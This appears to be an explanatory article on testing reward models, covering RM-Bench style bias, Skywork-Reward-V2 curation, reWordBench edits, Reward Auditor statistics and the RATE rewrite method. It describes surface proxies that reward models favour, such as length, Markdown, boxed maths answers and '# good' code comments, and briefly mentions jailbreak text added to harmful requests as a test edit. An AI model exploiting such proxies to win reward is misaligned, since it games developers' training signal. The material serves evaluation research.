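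The estimate assumes that the effects of correctness and style add up, that style has the same effect on every pair, that the noise has the same spread in all nine cells, and that rewriting an answer leaves its correctness as easy to see as before. These assumptions hold only roughly. Easy and Hard each mix small differences in style (detailed versus short) with large ones (Markdown versus short), and the unequal steps of 0.56 and 0.75 show that the effect was not quite symmetrical. The overall row also pools domains that behave very differently. The estimate supports the conclusion that style mattered about as much as correctness overall, but it is too rough to rank two models with similar ratios.

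### What changed by 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a successor with the same number of parameters that scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. An experimental version trained on more data reaches 93.5% on Hard. In a separate run, Nandakishore found an overall accuracy of 92.3% on RM-Bench, close to the 92.8% that the developers report for the main model.

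A higher Hard score can come from better detection of errors, from a weaker preference for style, or from both. A more recent experiment shows how far the second route can go alone. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B, estimated how each training pair affected its losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, and retrained it with the pairs reweighted to improve Hard at the expense of Easy. Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14. The table applies the same calculation as before:

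| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
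| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Reweighting cut the Gemma model's style effect by about two-thirds but also slightly weakened its response to correctness. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The reweighting targeted RM-Bench, so RM-Bench is no longer an independent test of that model. On RewardBench 2, which was not a target, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

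The Skywork models improved mainly through a higher measured response to correctness (c). If the 2024 model had kept its style penalty on the Hard side but gained the V2 model's c, its Hard accuracy would have been about 81%. With only the smaller style penalty, it would have been about 55%. Normal accuracy also rose from 74.7% to 95.0%, which a weaker effect of Markdown on the scores could not have caused. The calculation can't tell whether c rose because the model responded more strongly to correctness or because its scores were less noisy.

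#### What explains the rise

The V2 models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the best have 8 billion parameters, so the main change is in the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs. Over eight rounds, people labelled some of them using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples. Each round concentrated on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest, which left 26 million pairs. The experimental "40M" version adds pairs from the 14 million rejects, with their labels reversed.

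More data alone does not explain the improvement. When the developers trained a reward model on all the popular public preference sets combined, without curation, it averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench. They also compared ways of cleaning an early part of the data. After eight rounds, the average score across several benchmarks was 72.2 with the original labels, 74.2 with filtering by models alone, and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the labels that seemed wrong raised it to 83.0. This is decent evidence for human-guided curation, but because the averages mix several benchmarks, they do not show what raised Hard accuracy.

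The starting model also affects the score. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave 86.5% on Hard with Llama 3.1 8B but 70.1% with Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Overlap between the training data and the test could also explain the result. The developers removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, but that filter cannot catch shorter prompts, such as the five-word one about Schrödinger's cat. They later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words across prompts and answers, used a language model to discard chance matches, and found no real overlap. However, the developers ran these checks themselves, and word matching can miss a paraphrased question. They also charted benchmark scores after each round of curation. If those scores influenced their choices, RM-Bench would be a less independent test even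 without overlap.

Some evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that the improvement is real. On an internal test set, the main model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, while one trained against a 2024 Skywork model of the same size averaged 31.6. The V2 models are most likely better at finding errors and less influenced by length and Markdown, though it is unclear how much of the last few points of improvement would hold up on new questions. High-scoring models can still have other biases, some of which are visible in their internal representations.

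### Weaknesses of the test

Shortening an answer can remove useful content. In chat, the short right answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones average 406, so a model meant to measure helpfulness could reasonably score the detailed answer higher despite its mistake.

Lost content can't fully explain the 2024 results, though. Shortening cut the length of the right answers by 89% in chat but only 36% in maths and 20% in code, yet the best model's Hard accuracy was lower in maths and code than in chat.

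Removing Markdown from the right answers in the safety set also shortened them from 385 tokens to 172, far more than one would expect from deleting asterisks and headings. Comparisons between detailed and Markdown answers therefore vary length as well as formatting. In the chat set, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones, so a preference for length slightly lowers even Normal accuracy.

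The right and wrong answers also sometimes differ in more than the error. In the published detailed answers about Schrödinger's cat, only the right one gives the year of the thought experiment and the physicist's nationality. A model might score it higher for those details, even if the word "entanglement" had no effect on the score. The RM-Bench paper describes checks on the original answers but no separate check on the rewrites, so readers can't tell from it how many short "wrong" answers lost their error in the summary.

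The benchmark tests only two surface features, length and Markdown. It does not measure others, such as the strong preference for code without any explanation that Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed in one Tulu model. Another limit is that GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour their style, though none of the models they tested was built on it.

The evidence that RM-Bench predicts the quality of trained policies is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The paper compares the scores of four reward models, trained on different data, with the results in maths, code and safety of the policies trained against them. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The abstract calls RM-Bench's correlation strong, while the body of the paper calls it moderate. The p-values correspond to 12 data points, which fits four models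 measured on three kinds of task. If those points are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap so much that the data cannot show that RM-Bench predicts better. The paper also uses Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because code usually comes in one style, and this choice could have affected the correlation.

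### Building stress pairs for a new domain

To extend their method, Liu, Yao and colleagues recommend the maths and code procedure where answers can be checked automatically, and the chat procedure with human checking elsewhere. The recipe below adds safeguards against the weaknesses above. Its example domain is tenancy law, where the score should measure whether an answer is legally correct.

1. **Choose questions and define an error.** Pick questions whose answers an expert can look up. An error should change what the reader would do, such as giving one month's notice where the law requires two. Leave out questions on which experts disagree.

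2. **Write both answers with one model.** Sample several answers to each question and keep one right and one wrong. If the model rarely errs, have it alter one fact in a right answer and leave every other sentence alone. Record the words that carry the error. Sampled errors are more realistic, while inserted ones are easier to control, so a mixture is useful if the results stay separate.

3. **Check the originals.** Two experts judge each answer without knowing which is supposed to be wrong. Drop the question if they disagree with each other or with the intended label.

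4. **Rewrite both answers in four styles.** Use short plain, short with Markdown, detailed plain and detailed with Markdown. RM-Bench has no short Markdown style, which makes it hard to separate formatting from length. Give the rewriting model the same instructions for right and wrong answers, and tell it to keep the sentence with the critical fact word for word.

5. **Check every rewrite.** A right answer must still be right and must still answer the question. A wrong answer must still contain the recorded error and no new one. Adding or removing Markdown should leave the words unchanged, which a simple program can verify by deleting the markup and comparing the texts. For short versions, list the claims in the right and wrong answers and confirm that they match except for the error. Within each style, keep the two lengths within about 10% of each other. If one version fails, repair it or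 drop the whole question, because dropping single versions would put different questions in different cells. Some unintended changes will get through, and there are statistical corrections for those.

6. **Have people rank some of the hardest pairs.** Show experts a sample in which the right answer is short and plain and the wrong one is detailed and formatted. If they often prefer the wrong answer even when asked only about correctness, the short versions have probably lost too much.

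7. **Score the answers and report every cell.** Four styles give 16 combinations instead of nine. Report each domain separately, and include the cells in which the wrong answer is plainer, since those expose a model like SOLAR. Averaging several cells reduces the sampling error by less than the number of comparisons suggests, because the same questions appear in each, so estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

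8. **Compare right answers with each other.** The difference in score between the detailed and short versions of the same right answer measures the style effect directly, without the bell-curve assumption. Set it beside the average difference between right and wrong answers in the same style. If changing the style moves the score by more than changing the law does, the model is not yet a usable judge of tenancy advice.

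9. **Keep the questions out of training.** Hold back a set that nobody uses to choose training data, tune the model or decide when to stop. If developers start training on pairs of this kind, write new ones with different errors and a different rewriting model.

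## Paraphrases and harmless edits: does the ranking hold?

RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, which developers already suspect of affecting scores. A quality model's scores may also depend on features developers haven't thought of, such as a choice of synonym or the spacing around a comma. Testers can look for these by making many kinds of harmless edits and checking whether the model still ranks the same answer higher.

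Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited the preference pairs in RewardBench in 28 different ways. They call a model robust if its output stays the same when the meaning does. In its strictest form, this requires an answer to keep its score:

r(x, y) ≈ r(x′, y′)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and x′ and y′ are the edited versions. The benchmark mainly uses a weaker condition, which concerns only the order of the two answers:

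r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected) exactly when r(x′, chosen′) > r(x′, rejected′)

Wu and colleagues prefer the weaker condition, that the ranking holds, because few edits are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but makes it uglier, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both answers are put in quotation marks, both scores should drop by about the same amount and the order should hold. Raw scores also have no fixed zero point, so an edited prompt can shift both scores without changing any preference.

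The benchmark reports the fall in ranking accuracy, which can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If an edit makes 15 of those wrong and corrects 10 of the other 20, accuracy falls by only 5 points although 25 rankings changed. Counting the changes in each direction as well would reveal this.

### The three groups of edits

The first group contains nine edits made with fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer. Another, called Ignore Above, places the better answer before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it.

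The second group has ten edits that imitate ordinary noise and variation. In one, Meta's Llama 3 70B paraphrases the prompt and both answers, so "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Another replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 30% of the words.

The remaining edits are for particular subjects. One edit for Python code adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the right program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, which doesn't change what either program does. For harmful requests, Wu and colleagues add a jailbreak, text meant to trick a chatbot into complying, and check whether the reward model still prefers the refusal.

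Some of these edits are less harmless than others. One converts text to speech and back, which turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark" in the paper's example. Another encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. A model may fail on that edit because it cannot decode the prompt, rather than because it relies on surface features.

### How far accuracy fell

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven give each answer a score, and three compare two answers and pick one. Accuracy fell substantially across models and edits, in many cases to below 50%, and larger models were not noticeably more robust than smaller ones. Among the seven scoring models, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. Some of those changes could be due to chance if the leading models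 had similar accuracy.

They also trained a reward model of their own in the ordinary way on HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers. Its results by category were:

| Category | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Drop from paraphrases | Drop from other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
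| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Chat Hard contains conversations in which the difference between the answers is subtle, and there the edits left the model little better than guessing. But except in safety, paraphrases did much less damage than the other edits. Someone who expects only normal variation in wording should look at the paraphrase column, while someone who expects users to paste in odd text should care about the last one. (The paper's appendix says that paraphrases do not apply to maths and code, so it is unclear which pairs the paraphrase figure for reasoning covers.)

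### The boxed answer

The format of the maths pairs in RewardBench accidentally reveals which solution is right. The right solution always puts its final answer in \boxed{}, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around it, while the wrong solution always puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". A rule that picked the boxed answer would score 100% on these pairs without checking the maths.

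A length baseline would not have revealed this problem with the box, because picking the longer answer does worse than guessing on RewardBench.

Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. In the case they highlight, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The raw scores fell for right solutions and rose for wrong ones, as a preference for the box would predict. General confusion would not explain why the wrong solutions gained.

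Still, 73% is far above the 0% that a model would get if it always picked the boxed answer. If the original accuracy was 95%, the rough calculation used for RM-Bench gives correctness a weight of about 1.13 units and the box about 0.52, a little less than half as much. If both answers had the same format, accuracy would have been about 87%. These estimates depend on the same assumptions as before, but a tester could measure same-format accuracy directly by boxing both answers and then neither.

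The swap cannot show where the preference came from. The models may have learned it from training data with the same formatting convention or from examples in RewardBench itself.

### Brittleness or a surface proxy?

If typos change a model's ranking of two answers, the model may reward clean text, or it may only be brittle. To tell which, the tester can make the same edit to both answers, then to the right answer alone, then to the wrong one alone.

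The table shows how typos would affect three invented scorers. It uses the same bell-curve model as the RM-Bench calculation, and each scorer ranks 80% of the clean pairs correctly. Typos double the random variance in an answer's score for the brittle scorer, and lower the score by 0.6 units for the scorer that rewards clean text.

| Scorer | No typos | Typos in both | Typos in right answer only | Typos in wrong answer only |
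|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores typos | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brittle | 80% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Rewards clean text | 80% | 80% | 60% | 93% |

The scorer that rewards clean text passes the test when typos are added to both answers, because the two penalties cancel. The same cancellation makes it fair to compare rankings when an edit isn't quite neutral, but it also means that most of reWordBench is better at finding brittleness than surface proxies.

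The one-sided edits, such as swapping the maths format or adding "good" and "bad" comments to code, are more useful for finding proxies. The benchmark includes a control for the comments, in which both programs get "# bad" after every line. If accuracy falls much further when the wrong program gets "# good" than in the control, the model is treating the comments as evidence of quality.

Results from paraphrasing are harder to interpret. If a model recognises better answers by certain stock phrases, paraphrasing both answers may remove those phrases and lower its accuracy. But accuracy could also fall because the model is brittle, it had memorised the original test pairs, or the paraphrases damaged the content. Testing whether the model's internal features also shift requires access to its activations.

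### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Llama 3 70B wrote one paraphrase, y′, of every answer in the training set. The model then learned to minimise

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating. The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating, and the second penalises a gap between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. They set α to 10, so a gap of half a point costs as much as missing the human rating by about 1.6 points.

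| Category | Original pairs, ordinary training | Original pairs, paraphrase training | Edited pairs, ordinary training | Edited pairs, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on the edited pairs rose by three to four points in three of the four categories. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

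According to the paper's abstract, the method roughly halves the degradation on Chat Hard. The drop did shrink from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from the model scoring lower on the original pairs. In safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 even though the model got worse on both the original and the edited pairs, so a smaller drop alone does not show that a model has improved.

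Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on edited pairs is the better guide to quality, because the original figures may partly reflect overfitting. The box shows that this concern is reasonable, but some of the lost accuracy may have reflected real ability.

The training carried over surprisingly well to other kinds of edit. On Chat Hard, the drop from edits other than paraphrases fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. It isn't clear why the model improved most on edits it wasn't trained on. Extra data alone does not seem to explain it. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as further training examples with the same ratings, accuracy on the edited pairs was lower in every category than with the equal-score penalty.

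They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices, with a win rate that reached 59% across all their comparisons. However, Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so it may favour its own wording. When they compared only answers within three tokens of each other in length, win rates ranged from 52% to 58% on samples of 100 to 250. At that sample size, 52% is compatible with no difference.

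*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces a different training method, Crome, which adds two kinds of answer pairs to the training data. In some pairs, one answer is worse on a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, which trains the model to be sensitive to substance. Other pairs differ mainly in surface features and are labeled as ties, which trains the model to ignore those features. The paper reports better accuracy than its baselines on most of the reWordBench edits it tested and on the original RewardBench, so a model can become more robust without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs.

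### Is the shift larger than chance?

A 20-point fall on hundreds of pairs hardly needs a statistical test, but smaller shifts do. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, offer a method based on confidence instead of accuracy. A model's confidence in a pair is

M = sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

which is the probability from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let M′ be the confidence after an edit and D = M − M′ the loss of confidence. Because each pair serves as its own control, differences in difficulty between pairs do not blur the comparison. Confidence can also reveal a weakening preference before any ranking changes.

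The method summarises the N differences in two ways:

t = mean(D) / (standard deviation(D) / √N)

effect size = mean(D) / standard deviation(D)

The t statistic helps decide whether there is a shift. The effect size measures how large the shift is relative to its variation between pairs, and it does not grow just because the tester collects more data.

To turn t into a p-value, Zang and colleagues use a sign-flip permutation test. If the edit had no systematic effect, a loss of confidence on any given pair would be as likely as an equal gain. The tester can therefore flip the sign of each D at random, compute t again, and repeat this B times. If c of the random runs give a t at least as large as the real one, then

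p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real result among the possible outcomes, so p can never be zero. With 999 random runs, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

This test assumes that the differences would be symmetrical around zero if the edit had no effect. They don't have to follow a bell curve, and in the audit they often didn't. The symmetry assumption can fail when the model starts out very confident, since a confidence of 0.98 can drop a long way but barely rise. With several hundred pairs, this usually matters little for a test of the average.

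Suppose a tester edits 500 pairs and finds that confidence falls by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√500, or about 0.009, so t is about 3.35. Roughly 4 of 9,999 random runs would reach that value, giving a p-value of about 0.0005. The shift is almost certainly real, but it is small. The effect size is only 0.15, and average confidence might have gone from 0.75 to 0.72. With 50 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be about 1.06 and the test would not detect the shift.

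#### Many edits, many false alarms

A tester who tries ten harmless edits and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a real shift has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts. It sorts the p-values from the L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/L, and reports the shifts with the k smallest p-values.

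Of the ten p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, six are below 0.05. The procedure compares them in order with limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on, so it accepts only the first four. Zang and colleagues use a version that loosens the limit for edits in groups where real effects seem common and tightens it where they seem rare.

#### How large a shift is too large?

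Statistical significance does not show whether a shift is large enough to matter, so the user chooses a tolerable margin, m. The paper is inconsistent about what m measures. It first defines a model as acceptable if its expected confidence falls by no more than m, which makes m a difference in probability. Its decision rule then compares m with the effect size, which is measured in standard deviations.

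In the worked example, a margin of 0.05 would give opposite verdicts for the average fall in confidence and the effect size. The average fall in confidence is 0.03, which is within the margin, but the effect size is 0.15, three times the margin. The fall in confidence is easier to explain to whoever chooses the margin, but either measure works if the tester uses it throughout.

For the 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.012 to 0.048, so the tester can be reasonably confident that the fall is greater than zero and smaller than 0.05. For the 50 pairs, the interval runs from about −0.025 to 0.085, so the fall could be zero or unacceptably large. A model therefore doesn't pass just because its fall isn't statistically significant.

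### What the audit of 26 models found

Zang and colleagues audited 26 models on RM-Bench, using five edits that changed only the prompt and five that changed only the answers. The table, based on the paper's published results, shows how many models became significantly less confident on the chat questions.

| Edit | Models with a significant fall, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 |
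| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
| Typos in the prompt | 11 |
| Random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Random web link after the prompt | 13 |
| Longer answers | 4 |
| Answers in Markdown | 9 |
| Synonyms in the answers | 20 |
| Answers translated into another language | 22 |
| Translated, longer answers in Markdown | 11 |

In total, 107 of the 260 tests showed a significant fall. Chance alone would produce about 13 at the 5% level, so most of the falls are probably real. According to the text, 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of edit, but the published results show 22 models with at least one significant fall and 15 with a significant fall in both groups.

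The four models whose confidence never fell significantly were not necessarily robust. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, lost some confidence under all ten edits, with effect sizes of up to 0.19. The test is also one-sided, so it ignores gains. The confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose when the answers became longer (effect size −0.38) or had Markdown added (−0.49). Zang and colleagues reasonably assume that a gain does not threaten the ranking, but someone looking for a surface proxy would want to know why it happened.

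Their finding that models are robust in maths and code but brittle in chat and safety seems too strong. A model that barely separates right answers from wrong ones, like the 2024 Skywork model on code, has little confidence to lose, so it can look robust. The result also depends on the benchmark. Rewriting maths answers in Markdown caused a significant fall for 15 of the 26 models on RewardBench 2, but for none on RM-Bench.

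To test whether the audit predicts how trained policies perform, Zang and colleagues trained policies against ten of the reward models, once with clean data and once with edited. The larger a reward model's effect size, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in ranking accuracy predicted this much less well (−0.26, p = 0.47). This is some evidence for measuring confidence as well as accuracy. But they picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

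The most serious doubt is whether the edits were harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the original solution correctly says that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday if the 1st is a Monday, but the longer version contains a counting error and gives Wednesday. In another, the original wrongly describes flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, as roast beef, and the version with synonyms no longer contains the error. These examples do not show how often such changes occurred. But synonyms were among the edits that models failed most often, and some of those failures may have been correct reactions to an answer that had become better or worse.

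## Measuring the effect of one attribute when rewrites are imperfect

Some edits in Zang and colleagues' audit changed facts as well as style, so a change in score did not always come from the feature under test. A tester who suspects that a quality model rewards length wants to know how much the score would change if only the length of an answer changed.

Statisticians call the average of such changes the average treatment effect, or ATE. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a paper at ICML, define it for a reward model as

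ATE = average of [ r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without the attribute) ]

Here x is the prompt, and the two versions of the answer y are identical except for the attribute, which might be length, positive sentiment or complexity. The average is over all the prompts and answers of interest. But a dataset contains only one version of each answer. If an answer is long, the dataset has no short answer that matches it in every other way.

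### Why long and short answers in a dataset are a poor comparison

The simplest estimate uses the answers as they are:

naive estimate = average score of long answers − average score of short answers

Suppose a reward model ignores length and gives one extra point to any answer with a worked example. If 70% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones contain a worked example, the long answers will score 0.3 points higher on average, even though the true effect of length is zero. Matching similar pairs would remove this error only if the tester had recorded which answers contain worked examples.

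### Why one rewrite is not enough

To get the missing version, the tester can ask a language model to make a long answer shorter, or a short one longer, and to change nothing else. The single-rewrite estimate is the average difference in score between the long and short versions, where one version in each pair is the original.

But language models rarely change only what they are told to change. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it was asked to change. If it corrects typos while shortening a sloppy long answer, the short version may score higher because it has fewer typos, and the quality model will wrongly appear to penalize length.

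A quick way to detect such side effects is to change the attribute back and score the text again. If the rewriting model changed only the attribute, this should restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues rewrote HH-RLHF answers to reverse their sentiment, then reversed it again, and found that the distribution of scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, had shifted from the original.

### Rewriting twice

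RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, compares two rewrites with each other and leaves the original out of the comparison:

1. Label each original answer as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Give it the result and ask it to switch the attribute back.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
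5. Average these differences over all the answers.

Written out, the difference for one answer is

d = r(x, second rewrite) − r(x, first rewrite), if the original had the attribute

d = r(x, first rewrite) − r(x, second rewrite), if it did not

and the estimate of the ATE is the average of d. Averaging separately over the originals that had the attribute and those that lacked it gives two further estimates, known as the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated. They can differ. Making a helpful answer unhelpful may cost more points than making an unhelpful one helpful gains.

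The paper illustrates the method with an attribute that should hardly matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that did and left the others alone. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and then back to "It was great to see some of my favorite stars". The scores for this review and for one that started with a consonant were:

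| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant, no added typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| First rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Single-rewrite effect of a vowel | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| RATE effect of a vowel | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For the first review, a single rewrite makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The typos caused that difference, and RATE removes it by comparing two versions without typos.

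The rewriting model doesn't have to correct every typo. In another review from the paper, GPT-4o cleaned up the first sentence and left the rest full of errors. Both rewrites had the same remaining errors, so they scored almost the same (0.06177 and 0.06195), while the original scored 0.05196. These scores come from a reward model with a much smaller scale.

Reber and colleagues put the cost of rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice at roughly $60, using OpenAI's discounted batch service. At that rate, about an eighth of a cent per rewrite, the same procedure on 1,000 answers of similar length would cost less than $3, plus the cost of scoring them. Having people check the rewrites would usually cost far more.

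### Experiments where the answer was roughly known

In the full version of the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied how many words had typos and scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, another open reward model. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The single-rewrite error depends on how unevenly typos are spread between originals that start with a vowel and those that start with a consonant. Correcting typos lowers the estimate for the vowel group and raises it for the consonant group. If the groups were the same size and had typos at the same rate, the two errors would cancel in the overall average. A tester who knew that the groups matched in this way could save money by rewriting once, but this is hard to know for features nobody has listed.

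The second experiment concerned length and used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since length should have little effect on whether a classifier calls a review positive. Reber and colleagues built eleven versions of a film-review dataset, each with about 9,000 reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

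The naive estimate rose strongly as length and sentiment became more closely linked. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while RATE's held steady. The classifier might have learned a small length effect in training, so the true effect may not be exactly zero. RATE's steadiness is therefore better evidence of its accuracy than its closeness to zero, because the classifier was the same in all eleven tests and its response to length should not have depended on which reviews the testers sampled.

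RATE's estimate also stayed nearly constant in a similar test of how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores, where the true effect was presumably positive, but a single rewrite did almost as well. These experiments show that RATE can remove errors caused by correlated features, but none of them tested it on a large effect whose exact size was known.

### How much of length bias was real?

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive method and RATE to FsfairX, ArmoRM and a reward model from NCSOFT. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare models with different scales. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

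The appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, with ArmoRM's scores for each version. Four were originally long and four short. The length effect calculated from these scores is 0.014 with the naive method, 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. The longer version scores higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons and in five of the eight RATE comparisons. Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length effect, but they show how much the result can depend on the method.

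NCSOFT designed its model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The improvement is smaller by the RATE estimate than by the naive one, and the training may have accidentally made the model penalise complexity. Any developer who relies on the naive estimate could introduce a similar penalty. Suppose long answers score 0.5 standard deviations higher than short ones, with 0.1 due to length and 0.4 due to better content. If a developer trains the model until both groups have the same average score, and the model still gives content its full value, it will penalise length by 0.4 standard deviations.

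Some evidence suggests that newer models overcorrect in this way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer (184 words on average) first with a concise correct answer (171 words) and then with a wordier version of the same correct answer (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, chose it less often.

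This experiment used a single rewrite, so some of the drop could come from other changes Llama 3.1 8B made while adding more than 300 words. General tidying would tend to raise the scores of the wordy answers, though, so it would not explain why they lost more often. A RATE version would shorten the wordy answers again and compare the shortened answers with the wordy ones.

### The two assumptions

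Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. GPT-4o must be no more likely to fix typos when it shortens an answer than when it lengthens one. The second is that the effects add up:

score = part that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting leaves alone + part that depends on features that rewriting may change

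Call the first part A and the second part E. For an answer that was originally long, the first rewrite scores A(short) + E₁ and the second scores A(long) + E₂. RATE therefore gives

A(long) − A(short) + (E₂ − E₁)

If rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, E₂ − E₁ averages zero and only the effect of length remains. A single rewrite instead leaves E₀ − E₁, where E₀ is the term for the original text with its typos. This difference need not average zero.

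The second assumption fails if, for example, a model rewards length only in polished answers. RATE compares polished answers with each other, so it would measure a length effect even in a dataset of rough answers where length made no difference. The paper presents the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all.

### Do they hold for length?

The first assumption is hard to defend for length. Shortening tends to remove content and lengthening tends to add it, so the side effects are opposite. Suppose a quality model's score does not depend on wordiness but rises by 0.2 points for each useful fact. Suppose also that the rewriting model adds one useful fact whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens an answer. The longer rewrite will always have one more fact than the shorter one, so RATE will estimate a length effect of 0.2. A larger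 sample will not remove this error.

A rewrite meant to make an answer longer can also add information. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the RATE procedure to build pairs for length and four other features. Their example of a wordier answer starts from a sentence saying that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, and a model might prefer it for that extra information. Their models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1% of cases, but it is unclear how much of this preference was for length itself.

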